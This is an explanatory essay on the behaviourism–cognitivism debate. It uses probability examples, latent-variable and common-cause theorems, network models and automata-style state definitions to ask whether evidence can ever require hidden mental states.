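# Can behaviour be modelled without hidden mental states? Behaviourism and cognitivism as a question of evidence

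## What do behaviourists and cognitivists disagree about?

Behaviourism and cognitivism are families of views about how psychology should explain what people and animals do. Behaviourists hold that psychology can describe and explain behaviour without ultimately appealing to inner mental states. They trace behaviour to the stimuli an organism meets and to its past responses and their consequences. Cognitivists hold that explaining intelligent behaviour requires inner states that represent and process information.

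Behaviourism began as a revolt against introspection. In the late nineteenth century Wilhelm Wundt and his followers trained observers to report the elements of their own conscious experience, but laboratories often could not reproduce each other's reports. One notorious dispute was over whether people ever have thoughts without images. In 1913 the American psychologist John B. Watson proposed abandoning the project. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, he wanted psychology to ignore consciousness and start from the observable fact that organisms respond to stimuli. Behaviourism was hugely popular among psychologists from the 1920s until around 1960, when cognitive science took shape, helped by the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1959 review of a behaviourist book on language.

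That history doesn't show that evidence settled the disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* cites the psychologist Paul Meehl, who remarked in 1978 that theories in his field tend to disappear because researchers lose interest in them, and seldom because anyone refutes them.

### Three kinds of behaviourism

Methodological behaviourism is the rule that psychologists should study behaviour, not mental states, because science needs objects that anyone can observe and mental states are private. Watson is its main author.

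Analytical behaviourism is a claim about what mental words mean. On this view, saying that someone believes she has a dental appointment at two o'clock describes what she tends to do, such as leaving the house at half past one, rather than an internal state that causes her to leave. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle held a version of this view, and Carl Hempel claimed in 1949 that every meaningful psychological statement translates into statements about physical behaviour. The translations proved hard to finish. Turning up at two shows that she believes she has an appointment only if she wants to keep it, so a translation of "believes" also has to translate "wants", which is another mental word.

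Psychological behaviourism is a research programme that tries to explain behaviour by external stimuli, responses, learning histories and reinforcement (consequences that make a response more frequent). If a hungry rat gets food whenever it presses a lever while a light is on, it will press more often when it is hungry and the light is on. Ivan Pavlov and Edward Thorndike did early work of this kind, and B. F. Skinner developed the programme most fully.

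Skinner accepted that thoughts and feelings exist, though people often take the name of his position, radical behaviourism, to mean that he denied them. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28* excerpts a 1945 paper in which he wrote that his toothache was "just as physical as my typewriter, though not public". He was interested in how anyone learns the word "toothache" when the people who teach it have no contact with the tooth. He thought that responses to private stimuli were common and that a science of behaviour had to account for them. In another passage that the Foundation reproduces, he complained that methodological behaviourists had made themselves unable to consider private events at all, whereas a radical behaviourist sometimes could, by inference. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* quotes his later, blunter remark that "the skin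 is not that important as a boundary."

Skinner's real objection was to explanations that stop at private events. He regarded thinking and classifying as behaviour, so psychology has to explain them too. The excerpts from the B. F. Skinner Foundation show that he also thought it was backwards to infer a private event from what a person says, since a science of behaviour should predict the response from a stimulus identified independently.

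The label "methodological" can mislead because it is used in two senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls radical behaviourism partly methodological because it studies behaviour and has no separate account of inner processing. Skinner used the word for the narrower rule that only public events count, which he rejected.

### What cognitivists want to add

*Mentalism as a Radical Behaviorist Views It* (Moore, 2013) collects statements of cognitivism from people who held it. The philosopher John Haugeland described it as roughly the position that only internal "cognitive processes" can explain intelligent behaviour. Owen Flanagan called the transformations in our heads the missing links between stimulus and response, and compared the behaviourist to someone who is satisfied that the Big Bang produced the present cosmos and doesn't care what happened in between. The usual model for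 these processes is a computer, whose software turns an input into an output by moving representations among memory locations.

Cognitivists typically argue that a person responds to the environment as she represents it. Someone who has been rewarded a thousand times for pointing at ice cream still won't point at it if she fails to recognise it as ice cream, or if she wants to hide it from somebody. Skinner would ask why she sees it as ice cream, and would look for the answer in her history.

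Cognitivists proposed computational processes without calling for a return to introspection. These processes are public and objective, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, unlike the private experiences that Watson wanted to ban.

The two sides also agree about evidence, at least in outline. In *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man* (1963), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars described a broad sense of "behaviourist" that covers any psychologist who uses behavioural criteria to confirm hypotheses about mental events. Such a psychologist may talk freely of pain, images and unconscious thought, and Sellars called this kind of behaviourism "simply good sense". The stricter kind limits psychology to finding correlations among terms that it defines by publicly accessible features of the organism and its surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes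 the broad kind as an attitude and the strict kind as a doctrine. A cognitivist who tests a theory of memory against errors and reaction times is a behaviourist only in the broad sense.

### Four claims that the dispute runs together

Behaviourism includes at least four claims, and much confusion comes from using evidence about one to argue against another.

1. The prediction claim: psychologists do not need inner states to predict behaviour.
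2. The explanation claim: they do not need inner states to explain it.
3. The existence claim: there are no such inner states.
4. The method claim: psychologists should not study them.

Watson came closest to holding all four. He said psychology should predict the reaction from the stimulus and leave consciousness alone, and he wrote in 1913 that "there are no centrally initiated processes". By 1925 he was calling "consciousness" another word for the soul.

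Skinner held the first two claims and rejected the third. He objected to inner states "not that they do not exist, but that they are not relevant" to an analysis of how behaviour depends on the environment, and he argued that the inner links in a lawful causal chain are dispensable. He took a middle position on the method claim. He allowed the study of private events, but in a 1987 passage that Moore reprints, he accused cognitive scientists of speculating about internal processes they had no appropriate means of observing.

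Analytical behaviourists fit the list awkwardly. Ryle accepted that people have beliefs but denied that these are hidden episodes behind the behaviour. He therefore denied the existence of the episodes but not of the beliefs.

Edward Tolman and Clark Hull, the leading behaviourists of the middle years, both kept the framework of stimulus and response but added internal factors between the two. Hull added variables such as drive and habit strength. Tolman wrote in 1948 that a rat works incoming stimuli up into a tentative map of its environment, and that this map finally determines the response. Tolman's view contradicts the explanation claim, yet histories of the subject list him as a behaviourist.

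The claims also depend on each other less than the dispute suggests. If inner states do not exist, no true explanation can need them, but positing them might still help with prediction. Someone can fully accept the prediction claim and still want to know why the predictions are correct. The method claim is advice, which could be good in 1913 and bad fifty years later without any change in what minds contain.

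### Models with and without a hidden state

To state the prediction claim precisely, let s be the stimulus together with the history before it, r the response, and m a hidden state of the organism. A probability model assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and P(r | s) is the probability of r given s. A behavioural model gives P(r | s) for every s and does not include m.

Suppose an employee lives next to a student house. Her office manager knows which nights the students had a party (s), and he records whether she arrives late and whether she forgets her lunch (two responses, together r). He never observes how well she slept (m). Sleep quality is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity in the model on which observed quantities depend.

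Say that after a party she sleeps badly with probability 0.6. After a bad night she is late with probability 0.5, and after a good night with probability 0.1. The chance that she is late after a party, whatever her night was like, is

(0.6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.1) = 0.34.

This is a marginal probability. The marginal is what remains for the observed quantities once the modeller has summed over the latent ones, and in general

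P(r | s) = Σₘ P(m | s) × P(r | s, m),

where the sum runs over every value that m can take.

Suppose forgetting lunch has the same probabilities as lateness, 0.5 after a bad night and 0.1 after a good one. Suppose also that lateness and forgetting are unrelated among bad nights alone and among good nights alone. This is called conditional independence, meaning that two observed quantities are unrelated once a third is held fixed. The two mishaps will still look related in the manager's notes, because bad sleep, which he can't see, makes both more likely. After parties, they coincide on 15.4 per cent of mornings, whereas unrelated events with a 34 per cent chance each would coincide on about 11.6 per cent.

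A colleague could ignore sleep and write down a table of probabilities for the mornings after parties: both mishaps 15.4 per cent, lateness alone 18.6, a forgotten lunch alone 18.6, neither 47.4. The table and the sleep model are empirically equivalent for these mornings, meaning they give the same probability to every possible observation of an agreed kind. Whether they are equivalent depends on which kind of observation is agreed. If the employee wore a sleep tracker, the sleep model would assign probabilities to its readings, but the table would not.

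A mental representation is an inner state that stands for something and that the system uses because it stands for that thing. Nothing so far makes m a representation in this sense. The employee's bad sleep carries information about the neighbours' party, since bad nights are more common after parties. But it doesn't stand for the party, so it can't be wrong about it, and she doesn't consult it. Tolman's map is a representation, because the rat steers by it and it can be wrong about the maze. So even with evidence that a good model of some behaviour needs a latent variable, the cognitivist still has to show that the variable is a representation.

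### Summaries and hidden things

Some terms that look like names of inner states only abbreviate observations, so the word "hidden" may be misleading. In 1948, Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl called a term an intervening variable if it only summarises relations among observables, and a hypothetical construct if it refers to an as yet unobserved entity or process that the theorist supposes to exist. *On the “Strength” of Behavior*, a paper on behaviourist theory, restates the distinction, describing an intervening variable as fully defined by observations and a hypothetical construct as having surplus meaning beyond the observations that led to it.

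Their example of an intervening variable was electrical resistance, and their example of a hypothetical construct was electrons. If 12 volts across a wire drive a current of 2 amperes, its resistance is 6 ohms, which is just the ratio of voltage to current. Roitblat (2024) observes in *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding* that resistance therefore cannot explain the voltage drop, since the drop is part of its definition. A physicist who explains resistance by collisions between electrons and the wire's atoms makes a further claim about the world, which could be wrong. Roitblat applies the same reasoning to intelligence. If intelligence is defined as whatever intelligence tests measure, it only summarises correlations among the tests and cannot explain anyone's score.

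In practice, psychologists have moved from one kind of term to the other, often without noticing. Hull's drive looks like a summary if it only stands in for the hours since an animal last ate, and then a model whose s includes the feeding history loses nothing by dropping it. Gregory Kimble described such variables this way in 1985, as terms that relate to observable conditions on one side and behaviour on the other. But in 1989 Abram Amsel, who worked in Hull's tradition, insisted that the theory had always referred to hypothetical states inside organisms. Moore quotes both men and counts both as mentalists. The algebra doesn't distinguish the two readings, because the term is written as m in both.

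In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars told a story about how psychologists could legitimately introduce a hypothetical construct of this kind. He imagined a community whose language describes only public objects and behaviour. A genius named Jones notices that people act intelligently even when they say nothing, and proposes that an inner process modelled on speech goes on in them when they are silent. All of Jones's evidence is behavioural, but his "thoughts" can't be defined by behaviour, and they are in people in the way that molecules are in a gas. Physicists and chemists routinely use such terms, and Sellars saw no reason why psychologists shouldn't do the same.

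In *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man*, Sellars conceded that what psychologists interpret by postulating an inner sequence of events could in principle be stated "austerely", as correlations among behavioural states and properties. The correlations would have to include a great many facts about what a person would have said if someone had asked. Suppose somebody wrote them all out, and the austere version and the version with inner events gave the same probability to every response a person could make. No response would then favour either version. We therefore have to ask separately whether an observation could bear on each of the claims about prediction, existence, explanation and method.

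## Why can every model of behaviour be written as a sum over hidden states?

Sellars thought that somebody could in principle write a psychology without inner events. For probability models, the conversion takes only a few lines of algebra. A modeller can sum over the hidden state to get a behavioural model, or add a hidden state to a behavioural model, without changing the probability of any response. The argument has no agreed author, since both steps are elementary probability.

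### Taking the hidden state out

Start with a cognitive model that has a hidden state m. On any occasion m has exactly one value, so the response r can occur together with the first value of m, or together with the second, and so on. No two of these can happen at once, so their probabilities add up:

P(r | s) = Σₘ P(r and m | s).

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. So each term in the sum equals

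P(r and m | s) = P(m | s) × P(r | s, m).

Substituting this into the sum gives the formula from the employee example. If m varies continuously, as a level of confidence might, an integral replaces the sum. The derivation uses no facts about what m is or where it is. William Craig proved a corresponding result for theories written as sentences in a formal logic.

Researchers who fit cognitive models to behaviour do this routinely, because they can't observe m and have to compare the model with something they can observe. Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, treat an artificial agent as a hypothesis about what goes on inside a participant. The agent has beliefs about the task, attaches a value to each option and picks the one with the highest value. To test the hypothesis, they turn it into a behavioural model by calculating the probability of each observed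 action from the task inputs and the history before it, summing or integrating over the internal variables the experimenter can't see.

In one task studied by Ostwald and colleagues, people choose repeatedly between two options and learn which pays off more often. The agent's belief follows exactly from its past choices and rewards, so given that history, m has only one possible value and the sum has only one term. Ostwald and colleagues also show that this agent's Bayesian belief can be written equivalently as a Rescorla–Wagner rule, a formula from research on conditioning that adjusts an expectation by a fraction of the latest error. Both descriptions lead to the same decisions, though the first sounds cognitivist and the second was acceptable to behaviourists.

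Summing over the hidden states loses information. The sleep model implies that the employee is late after 34 per cent of parties, but the manager can't work out the sleep model from that figure. He would see the same figure if she slept badly after half the parties and was late with probability 0.6 after a bad night and 0.08 after a good one.

A behavioural model also contains unobserved quantities. The manager sees whether the employee arrives late or on time, but not a probability of 0.34. *From Behaviorism to Neobehaviorism*, an essay on stimulus-response theory, notes that the most important theoretical quantity in one such model was the probability of a response, which experimenters could only estimate. A behaviourist who rejected everything unobserved would have to give up P(r | s) too, so the disagreement is about unobserved states of the organism.

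### Putting a hidden state in

Suppose a rat presses a lever with probability 0.8 when a light is on and 0.3 when it is off, and these two probabilities are the whole behavioural model. A cognitivist can add a hidden state to this model in at least three ways.

The simplest hidden state, m, has only one possible value. P(m | s) is then 1 and P(r | s, m) equals P(r | s), so including m doesn't change the model's predictions.

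Another way is to make the hidden state a copy of the response. Let m be "press" with probability 0.8 in the light and 0.3 in the dark, and "don't press" otherwise, and let the response always match m. The sum then gives back 0.8 and 0.3. This m varies and completely determines what the rat does, but we can learn about it only by watching the lever. Saying that the rat pressed because it was in a pressing state is the sort of explanation Skinner complained about.

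The third construction looks much more like psychology. Before each trial, a number m between 0 and 1 is drawn at random, independently of the light. The rat presses if m is below 0.8 in the light, or below 0.3 in the dark. So on 30 per cent of trials it is disposed to press whether or not the light is on, on 50 per cent to press only if the light is on, and on 20 per cent not to press at all. The light and the rat's disposition on that trial together determine the response.

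This construction also works for every behavioural model. Information theorists call the general result the functional representation lemma. *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems* (Li and El Gamal, 2017) states that for any two random quantities X and Y, there is a third, Z, that is independent of X and together with X determines Y. If X is the stimulus and Y is the response, Z amounts to a choice among complete rules, each of which pairs every stimulus with a response.

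Two stimuli and two responses allow four such rules, of which the rat used three. But it could also use all four: always press (probability 0.24), press only in the light (0.56), press only in the dark (0.06) and never press (0.14). The probability of pressing would still be 0.8 in the light and 0.3 in the dark. Only the four-rule version includes a state in which the rat would press in the dark but not in the light. No single trial could reveal that state, because the light can't be both on and off.

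Li and El Gamal, whose aim was to prove theorems about data compression, use a different construction in their proof. They give each possible response its own random waiting time and divide it by the probability of that response given the stimulus. The response with the smallest result is selected. Psychologists have proposed models of decision making in which response tendencies race each other like this.

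So the bare claim that some hidden state lies behind a behaviour is too weak for a record of stimuli and responses to count against it. It is also much weaker than what cognitivists believe, because the m in the lever example satisfies it even though m represents nothing and could come from a random number generator.

### Suppes and Zanotti's theorem on common causes

A cognitivist usually wants a hidden state to explain why several responses occur together, not just reproduce how often one response occurs. Bad sleep, for example, explained why the employee tended to be late and without lunch on the same days.

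Suppes and Zanotti (1981), in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, made this demand precise. They wrote that if fever and headaches are correlated, we look for a disease behind both rather than treating one as the cause of the other. They required a common cause to make the observed quantities conditionally independent, and asked when a variable that does this exists.

Their theorem covers any finite set of two-valued quantities X₁, …, Xₙ. A hidden variable λ that makes them conditionally independent exists if and only if the quantities have a joint probability distribution. A joint distribution gives a probability to every complete combination of values, such as "yes to the first question, no to the second, yes to the third".

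One direction of the proof assumes that λ exists and constructs a joint distribution from it. For each value of λ, we multiply the separate probabilities of the quantities to get the probability of a complete combination. We then average these probabilities over the values of λ.

Conversely, if a joint distribution exists, we can give λ one value for each of the 2ⁿ complete combinations, with the same probability as that combination. Suppes, de Barros and Oas spell this out for three quantities, where λ has eight values, in *A Collection of Probabilistic Hidden-Variable Theorems and Counterexamples*. Each value of λ determines the value of every quantity. Given λ, the corresponding combination therefore has probability 1, which equals the product of the separate probabilities (1 × 1 × 1 for three quantities). The quantities are thus conditionally independent given λ, and averaging over λ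 returns the original joint distribution.

This construction applies the copying trick to a whole set of responses at once. The variable λ is just a relabelled list of the possible outcomes. Suppes and Zanotti warned that the artificial character of λ "severely limits its scientific interest", and that the mere theoretical existence of a common cause is often of no interest. Suppes and colleagues later called the construction purely mathematical, with no physical content of its own.

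Suppes and Zanotti ended with a more natural case, in which the hidden variable doesn't determine the observations. Suppose two test scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.64. A normally distributed hidden variable that correlates 0.8 with each score accounts for the whole relation, because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and no correlation remains once the variable is fixed. The same construction works for any positive correlation below 1, so the size of the correlation is no evidence that the hidden variable is real.

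Philosophers met the same difficulty with Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two events are correlated and neither can influence the other, they have a common cause. *On Reichenbach's common cause principle and Reichenbach's notion of common cause* points out that a probability model without such a cause can always be extended to include one. To disprove the principle, a critic would have to place further conditions on common causes and then show that no event at all meets them.

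### When the responses have no joint distribution

The theorem's condition is always met if the experimenter records every response on every occasion, because counting how often each combination of responses occurs gives the joint distribution. The condition can fail if the experimenter never records all the responses on the same occasion.

Suppose a survey has three yes/no questions, each respondent answers only two of them, and the two answers are always opposite, whichever pair is asked. No set of answers to all three questions could produce this, because if the first answer differs from the second and the second differs from the third, the first and third must be the same. Suppes and Zanotti used these correlations, −1 for every pair, to show that three quantities can lack a joint distribution.

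They also found the exact boundary for three quantities X, Y and Z that take the values 1 and −1 equally often. Write E(XY) for the average of X times Y, which is 1 if the two always agree and −1 if they never do. A joint distribution exists if and only if

−1 ≤ E(XY) + E(YZ) + E(XZ) ≤ 1 + 2 × the smallest of the three averages.

A joint distribution must satisfy these inequalities because in any single combination, either all three values agree and the products add up to 3, or one value differs from the other two and the products add up to −1. The average total therefore can't be lower than −1. The total is also at most 1 plus twice any one of the products, which gives the right-hand side. Suppes and Zanotti proved the converse by writing the probabilities of the eight combinations in terms of the three averages and one free number. They showed that whenever the inequalities hold, that number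 can be chosen so that no probability is negative.

The survey fails, with a total of −3. A milder pattern, in which each pair of answers disagrees three times out of four, also fails, because each average is −0.5 and the total is −1.5.

Dzhafarov (2018), in *On Joint Distributions, Counterfactual Values, and Hidden Variables in Understanding Contextuality*, found a flaw in the original wording of this result. If X and Y are jointly distributed, and so are Y and Z, then by the definition of a random variable all three are, so the inequality could never fail. Dzhafarov instead uses separate variables for separate contexts, so the answer to the first question is one variable when it is asked with the second question and another when it is asked with the third. A joint distribution of these variables always exists, but there may be none in which the two versions of each answer always match.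 Dzhafarov's version also drops the assumption that 1 and −1 are equally frequent, and it applies to an organism's responses to stimuli as well as to measurements in physics.

Data like the survey's would therefore refute only hidden states that settle a person's answer to each question regardless of the other question. A cognitivist can still let the hidden state or its effects depend on the pair of questions, because the stimulus s includes both. This dependence is harder to accept in physics, where it can mean that a particle's behaviour depends on the setting of a distant apparatus, than in psychology, where it would be unsurprising if one question affected how people answer another.

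### One table and several explanations

Suppose a person answers two yes/no questions, one after the other, many times. Both answers are "yes" with probability 0.4, and both are "no" with probability 0.4. "Yes" then "no" and "no" then "yes" each have probability 0.1. Each answer on its own is "yes" half the time, so if the answers were unrelated, all four probabilities would be 0.25.

Three quite different accounts fit these numbers exactly.

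- **Four fixed states.** The person is in one of four hidden states, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and each state fixes both answers. This is Suppes and Zanotti's construction.
- **Two moods.** The person is equally likely to be in an agreeable or a disagreeable mood. In the agreeable mood each answer is "yes" with probability 0.887, independently of the other. In the disagreeable mood the probability is 0.113.
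- **Repetition.** There is no hidden state. The first answer is "yes" half the time, and the second answer repeats the first with probability 0.8.

The figures for the moods come from a quadratic equation. If "yes" has probability p in one mood and 1 − p in the other, both answers are "yes" with probability ½p² + ½(1 − p)². Setting this equal to 0.4 gives p² − p + 0.1 = 0, whose solutions are about 0.887 and 0.113. Each mixed outcome then has probability p(1 − p) = 0.1, as required. The repetition account gives the same probabilities, since 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

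These accounts are empirically equivalent, so they all give the record the same probability. The Bayes factor between any two of them, which is the ratio of those probabilities, is therefore exactly 1, and a million more occasions of the same kind wouldn't help to choose among them.

Data can still rule out some hidden-state models. The two-moods account treats both answers alike within each mood, which not every table allows. Suppes and colleagues restate another theorem of Suppes and Zanotti's, that when the two mixed outcomes are equally probable, a hidden variable that treats both answers alike exists only if the correlation between the answers isn't negative. The correlation here is 0.6, but if the person had tended to contradict himself, the data would have ruled out the two moods and not the four fixed states.

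The same proportions can also arise when nothing links the answers. Suppose the person answers each question by tossing a fair coin, and a research assistant throws away three quarters of the inconsistent pairs because they look careless. Out of 1,000 pairs, 250 are "yes, yes" and 250 are "no, no", while about 63 of each mixed kind remain. The proportions among the remaining pairs are again 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. *Three representations of the Ising model* (Kruis and Maris, 2016) proved more generally that, for sets of two-valued observations, the same distribution can come from a model with a hidden common cause, a model in which the observations influence each other directly, or a model in which researchers see only cases selected for a common effect.

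The step from mutual influence to a hidden cause rests on an identity that the mathematician Mark Kac used in the 1960s:

exp(a²) = (1/√π) ∫ exp(2aθ − θ²) dθ.

In the simplest of these network models, every answer influences every other with equal strength, and the formula for the probability of a set of answers contains the exponential of the squared total score. Kac's identity replaces that exponential with an integral over a new variable θ. Inside the integral the total is no longer squared, so the expression splits into one factor for each answer. The answers are therefore independent given θ, and the result is the Rasch model, a standard tool of educational testing in which θ is the pupil's ability.

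Psychologists disagree about this choice when they model depression. Many treat it as a hidden condition that causes sleeplessness, fatigue and poor concentration. Others propose that sleeplessness causes fatigue, fatigue causes poor concentration, and depression is just the network of symptoms. Kistermann, Marsman and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks*, review the two families of models and find them closely related and sometimes statistically equivalent. They advise researchers to distinguish statistical models from theories of psychological phenomena. *Latent Variable Models and Networks* (2021) adds that an equivalent model in the other family need not be an equally plausible account of what produced the data. A restriction that makes sense in one family often has no clear meaning when translated into the other.

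The hidden state in the sum also need not be mental. The "mood" in the two-moods account could be a hormone level, or building work outside the window on some days and not others. Building work is a stimulus, so a behaviourist who discovered it would add it to s.

### Drifting criteria in perception experiments

The same ambiguity has complicated experiments on perception. Animals that judge a stimulus over and over tend to repeat their previous choices, and researchers often take this as a sign that the animals are learning from each trial or following a strategy.

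In *Limitations of a proposed correction for slow drifts in decision criterion*, Gupta and Brody (2022) simulated an animal that compares a noisy impression of the stimulus with an internal criterion on each trial and chooses "right" if the impression is above it. The criterion drifts slowly and at random, unaffected by choices or rewards. The animal still seems to repeat its choices, slightly after a success and more strongly after an error, because a criterion that has drifted far to one side produces both more errors and longer runs of the same choice. *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion* makes the same point with simulated agents that each complete 5,000 trials.

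Other researchers had proposed a correction for drift. A trial can't affect the choice before it, so they reasoned that any apparent influence backwards in time must come from drift, and that subtracting it from the apparent influence forwards should leave the real effect. Gupta and Brody found that this works when there is only drift. But when they gave the animal a real habit of repeating successful choices and no reaction to errors, the correction produced a spurious tendency to switch after errors. This matters for published results, because the International Brain Laboratory had used the correction to conclude that its animals, which seemed to repeat choices after errors, actually switched.

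Gupta and Brody did better by fitting a model with both drift and real updating, which recovered the true strategy from simulated data. They had to assume a particular form for each process, and such restrictions give a hidden state its testable consequences.

### Forcing the first answer

An experimenter can intervene as well as observe. In the two-question example, she could make the person say "yes" to the first question, whatever he would otherwise have said, and then let him answer the second freely.

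If the answers come from moods, making someone say "yes" doesn't put him in an agreeable mood. He is still equally likely to be in either mood, so his second answer is "yes" half the time. The four fixed states give the same result. But if people simply tend to repeat themselves, a forced "yes" should make a second "yes" more likely, just as an unforced one does.

| Account | Chance of a second "yes" after a free "yes" | Chance of a second "yes" after a forced "yes" |
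|---|---|---|
| Four fixed states | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Two moods | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Repetition | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The general reason, given in *An Introduction to Network Psychometrics* (Marsman, Borsboom and colleagues, 2017), is that changing one observed variable changes the others if they influence each other directly, but not if they merely share a hidden cause. The paper adds that this difference holds only if the observed variables don't feed back into the hidden cause. Saying "yes" might put people in a more agreeable mood, and then an explanation based on moods would also predict more than 0.5.

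Suppose the experimenter runs the forced trials and gets 0.5. That refutes the repetition account as it stands, though its defender could still argue that people repeat only answers they chose themselves. It doesn't refute behaviourism, because the behaviourist can add the forced trials to the table, so that s now records whether the first answer was free or forced, and enter a probability of 0.5 for a second "yes" after a forced one. The larger table fits all the results and has no hidden state.

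If the experimenter gets 0.8 instead, the moods and the four fixed states do not fit the result unless somebody adds feedback. But a cognitivist can propose another hidden state, a memory of the previous answer, that fits all the results. A forced "yes" sets this memory just as a free one would, and the second answer matches it 80 per cent of the time. Marsman and colleagues accept this. They write that an intervention can separate particular explanations but produces a new data set that again has two equivalent descriptions.

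So observations of an agreed kind can't favour "some hidden state" over "no hidden state", or the reverse. Enlarging the agreed kind to include interventions rules out particular models on both sides, but neither family as a whole. But the behaviourist could fill in the new rows of the table only after the experiment, because the original table had no entry for forced trials. The repetition account and the two-moods account each implied a specific number beforehand.

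## Can a record of past stimuli and responses replace an inner state?

In 1906 the zoologist H. S. Jennings described how *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal, responds to a cloud of red carmine grains released beside it. At first it goes on feeding. Then it bends to one side, and if the grains keep coming, it briefly reverses the current of water at its mouth. If that fails, it contracts into its tube for about half a minute. When it comes out and meets the carmine again, it skips the earlier steps and contracts at once. *Operant Behavior*, a textbook chapter by the psychologist John Staddon, quotes the description at length because the response is different although the stimulus and surroundings are the same as at the start.

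When an animal responds differently to the same stimulus, a cognitivist can say that its inner state has changed, and a behaviourist can say that its history has. The behaviourist can always give this answer, because s in a behavioural model includes the history. But histories get longer with every stimulus, and no animal has the same one twice, so nobody could fill in a table with a separate row for each. The behaviourist therefore needs a way to treat different histories as the same.

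### States as classes of histories

Staddon's chapter uses a thought experiment to define an animal's state in terms of its past stimuli. An experimenter has an unlimited supply of exact replicas of an animal and gives each replica a different sequence of stimuli. Suppose the replicas that received the sequences abc, acb, abb and acc all respond alike to any further sequence, however long. These four histories are then equivalent, and she can say that they put the animal in the same state. Staddon writes that, for the experimenter, postulating a state is "just a way of summarizing the effect of various past histories".

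If responses are a matter of probability, two histories h and h′ are equivalent when, for every sequence of future stimuli,

P(future responses | h, future stimuli) = P(future responses | h′, future stimuli).

A state is then a class of histories that are all equivalent to one another.

Two histories are equivalent if the animal would respond identically to any later sequence of stimuli after either one. If the same stimulus and response are added to both, they remain equivalent, because any later difference between the longer histories would also be a difference in what follows the original ones. An observer who knows which class of equivalent histories a record belongs to can therefore use the next stimulus and response to work out the next class, without the rest of the record. If each class is treated as a state, two tables describe the animal's behaviour. One lists the response to each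 stimulus in each state, and the other lists the state that follows.

The idea of replacing an inner state with a record of past stimuli and responses comes from automata theory, which Patrick Suppes also used for his stimulus-response machines. In 1956 Edward Moore considered a machine that can be studied only through its inputs and outputs, and called two of its states distinguishable if some sequence of inputs would produce different outputs from them. Two years later Anil Nerode showed that a finite machine can sort input sequences into accepted and rejected ones exactly when the sequences fall into finitely many classes of equivalent histories. The smallest such machine has one state for each class.

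Moore also found a limit to what an experimenter can learn from one box. Suppose a box has two buttons and a lamp that flashes red or green at each press. In state A both buttons give red. In state B the first gives green and the second gives red, and in state C both give green. After any press the box goes to state A. If the experimenter knew that the box was in one of two states, she could find out which by pressing the right button. But if she doesn't know which of the three it is in, one press may not be enough. If she presses the first button and sees green, the box was in B or C, and she can't find out which because it is now in A. If she starts with the second button and sees red, she can't separate A from B. With a second box in the same starting state, she could press a different button on each and identify that state.

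Animal experimenters don't have identical copies of an animal either, so they have to assume that different animals are alike, or that one animal has returned to an earlier state. Classes of histories depend partly on what an animal would have done in response to other stimuli, which a record of its actual behaviour leaves out. Sellars's austere psychology also depended on what an animal would have done.

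### Staddon's pigeons and worms

Staddon's book *Behaviorism* develops this definition into a position he calls theoretical behaviourism. In one of his examples, two pigeons are trained with two keys. The first gets about 50 food rewards for pecking the left key and then 300 for pecking the right. The second gets all 350 for pecking the right. On the last day of training, both peck only the right key. When the food stops, the second pigeon pecks the right key more and more slowly until it stops, while the first also tries the left. The pigeons behaved the same way at the end of training but differently afterwards, so present behaviour does not determine an animal's state.

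Howard Rachlin, another behaviourist, handles such cases by counting the whole history as the behaviour. Staddon objects that this doesn't compress the data, so it can't predict the effect of a new history. He would like to find a rule, perhaps that x rewards on the left, then y on the right, then z on the left always have the same effect as long as x + z = y.

His main evidence that psychology needs internal states comes from habituation, the waning of a reflex when a harmless stimulus repeats. The tiny worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* often turns when someone taps its dish, and it turns less as the taps continue. The response falls further when taps come every 10 seconds than when they come every 60. After a rest, however, it often recovers faster in animals that had the closely spaced taps. A single reflex strength can't explain both results, because the closely spaced taps would have left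 the reflex weaker by one measure and stronger by the other.

Staddon explains this with two memories. Each tap adds to both, and both then fade, one faster than the other. The more the animal has in the two memories combined, the less it responds. Suppose one worm has 0.4 in the fast memory and 0.1 in the slow one, and a second worm has the reverse. Both have a total of 0.5, so they respond equally to a tap now. If the fast memory halves every 10 seconds and the slow one every 100, then after 100 seconds the totals are about 0.05 and 0.20, and the first worm has recovered more.

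Staddon concludes that it is "nonsense" to think stimuli and responses alone can fully explain learning. The worm results rule out a model that describes a reflex's strength with a single number, but they are compatible with a table that covers every history, because it would make exactly the same predictions as the model with two memories. Staddon objects that the table would be infinitely long, so his argument is about economy.

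Theoretical behaviourism treats changes inside the organism as states, whereas Skinner treated private events as further stimuli and responses. Its theories describe how experience changes an organism but, unlike cognitivist theories, don't assume that the resulting states are mental or represent anything. Staddon compares a memory to a leaky bowl into which someone keeps emptying glasses of water.

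### A source with two hidden states

A simple artificial source with two hidden states, A and B, shows how far a record can replace an inner state. From A, the source either emits 0 and stays in A or emits 1 and moves to B, with equal probability. From B, it always emits 1 and returns to A. It takes no stimuli, so its record is just the symbols it has emitted so far. Researchers call it the even process because the number of 1s between any two 0s is always even.

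Suppose an observer tries to predict the next symbol from the last ten. If those ten include a 0, she counts the 1s since the most recent 0. An even count means the source is in state A, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. An odd count means it is in state B, so the next symbol must be 1.

If all ten symbols are 1s, she can't tell. From either state, the next two symbols are both 1 with probability ½, and the source then returns to the same state. Ten 1s in a row therefore have probability (½)⁵, or 1 in 32. With a window of twenty symbols, she can't tell only once in 1,024 times, but no window of fixed length always works. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* gives the reason in another form. The strings 010, 01110, 0111110 and so on never occur, and a source whose next symbol depended only on a fixed number of past symbols could not exclude them all.

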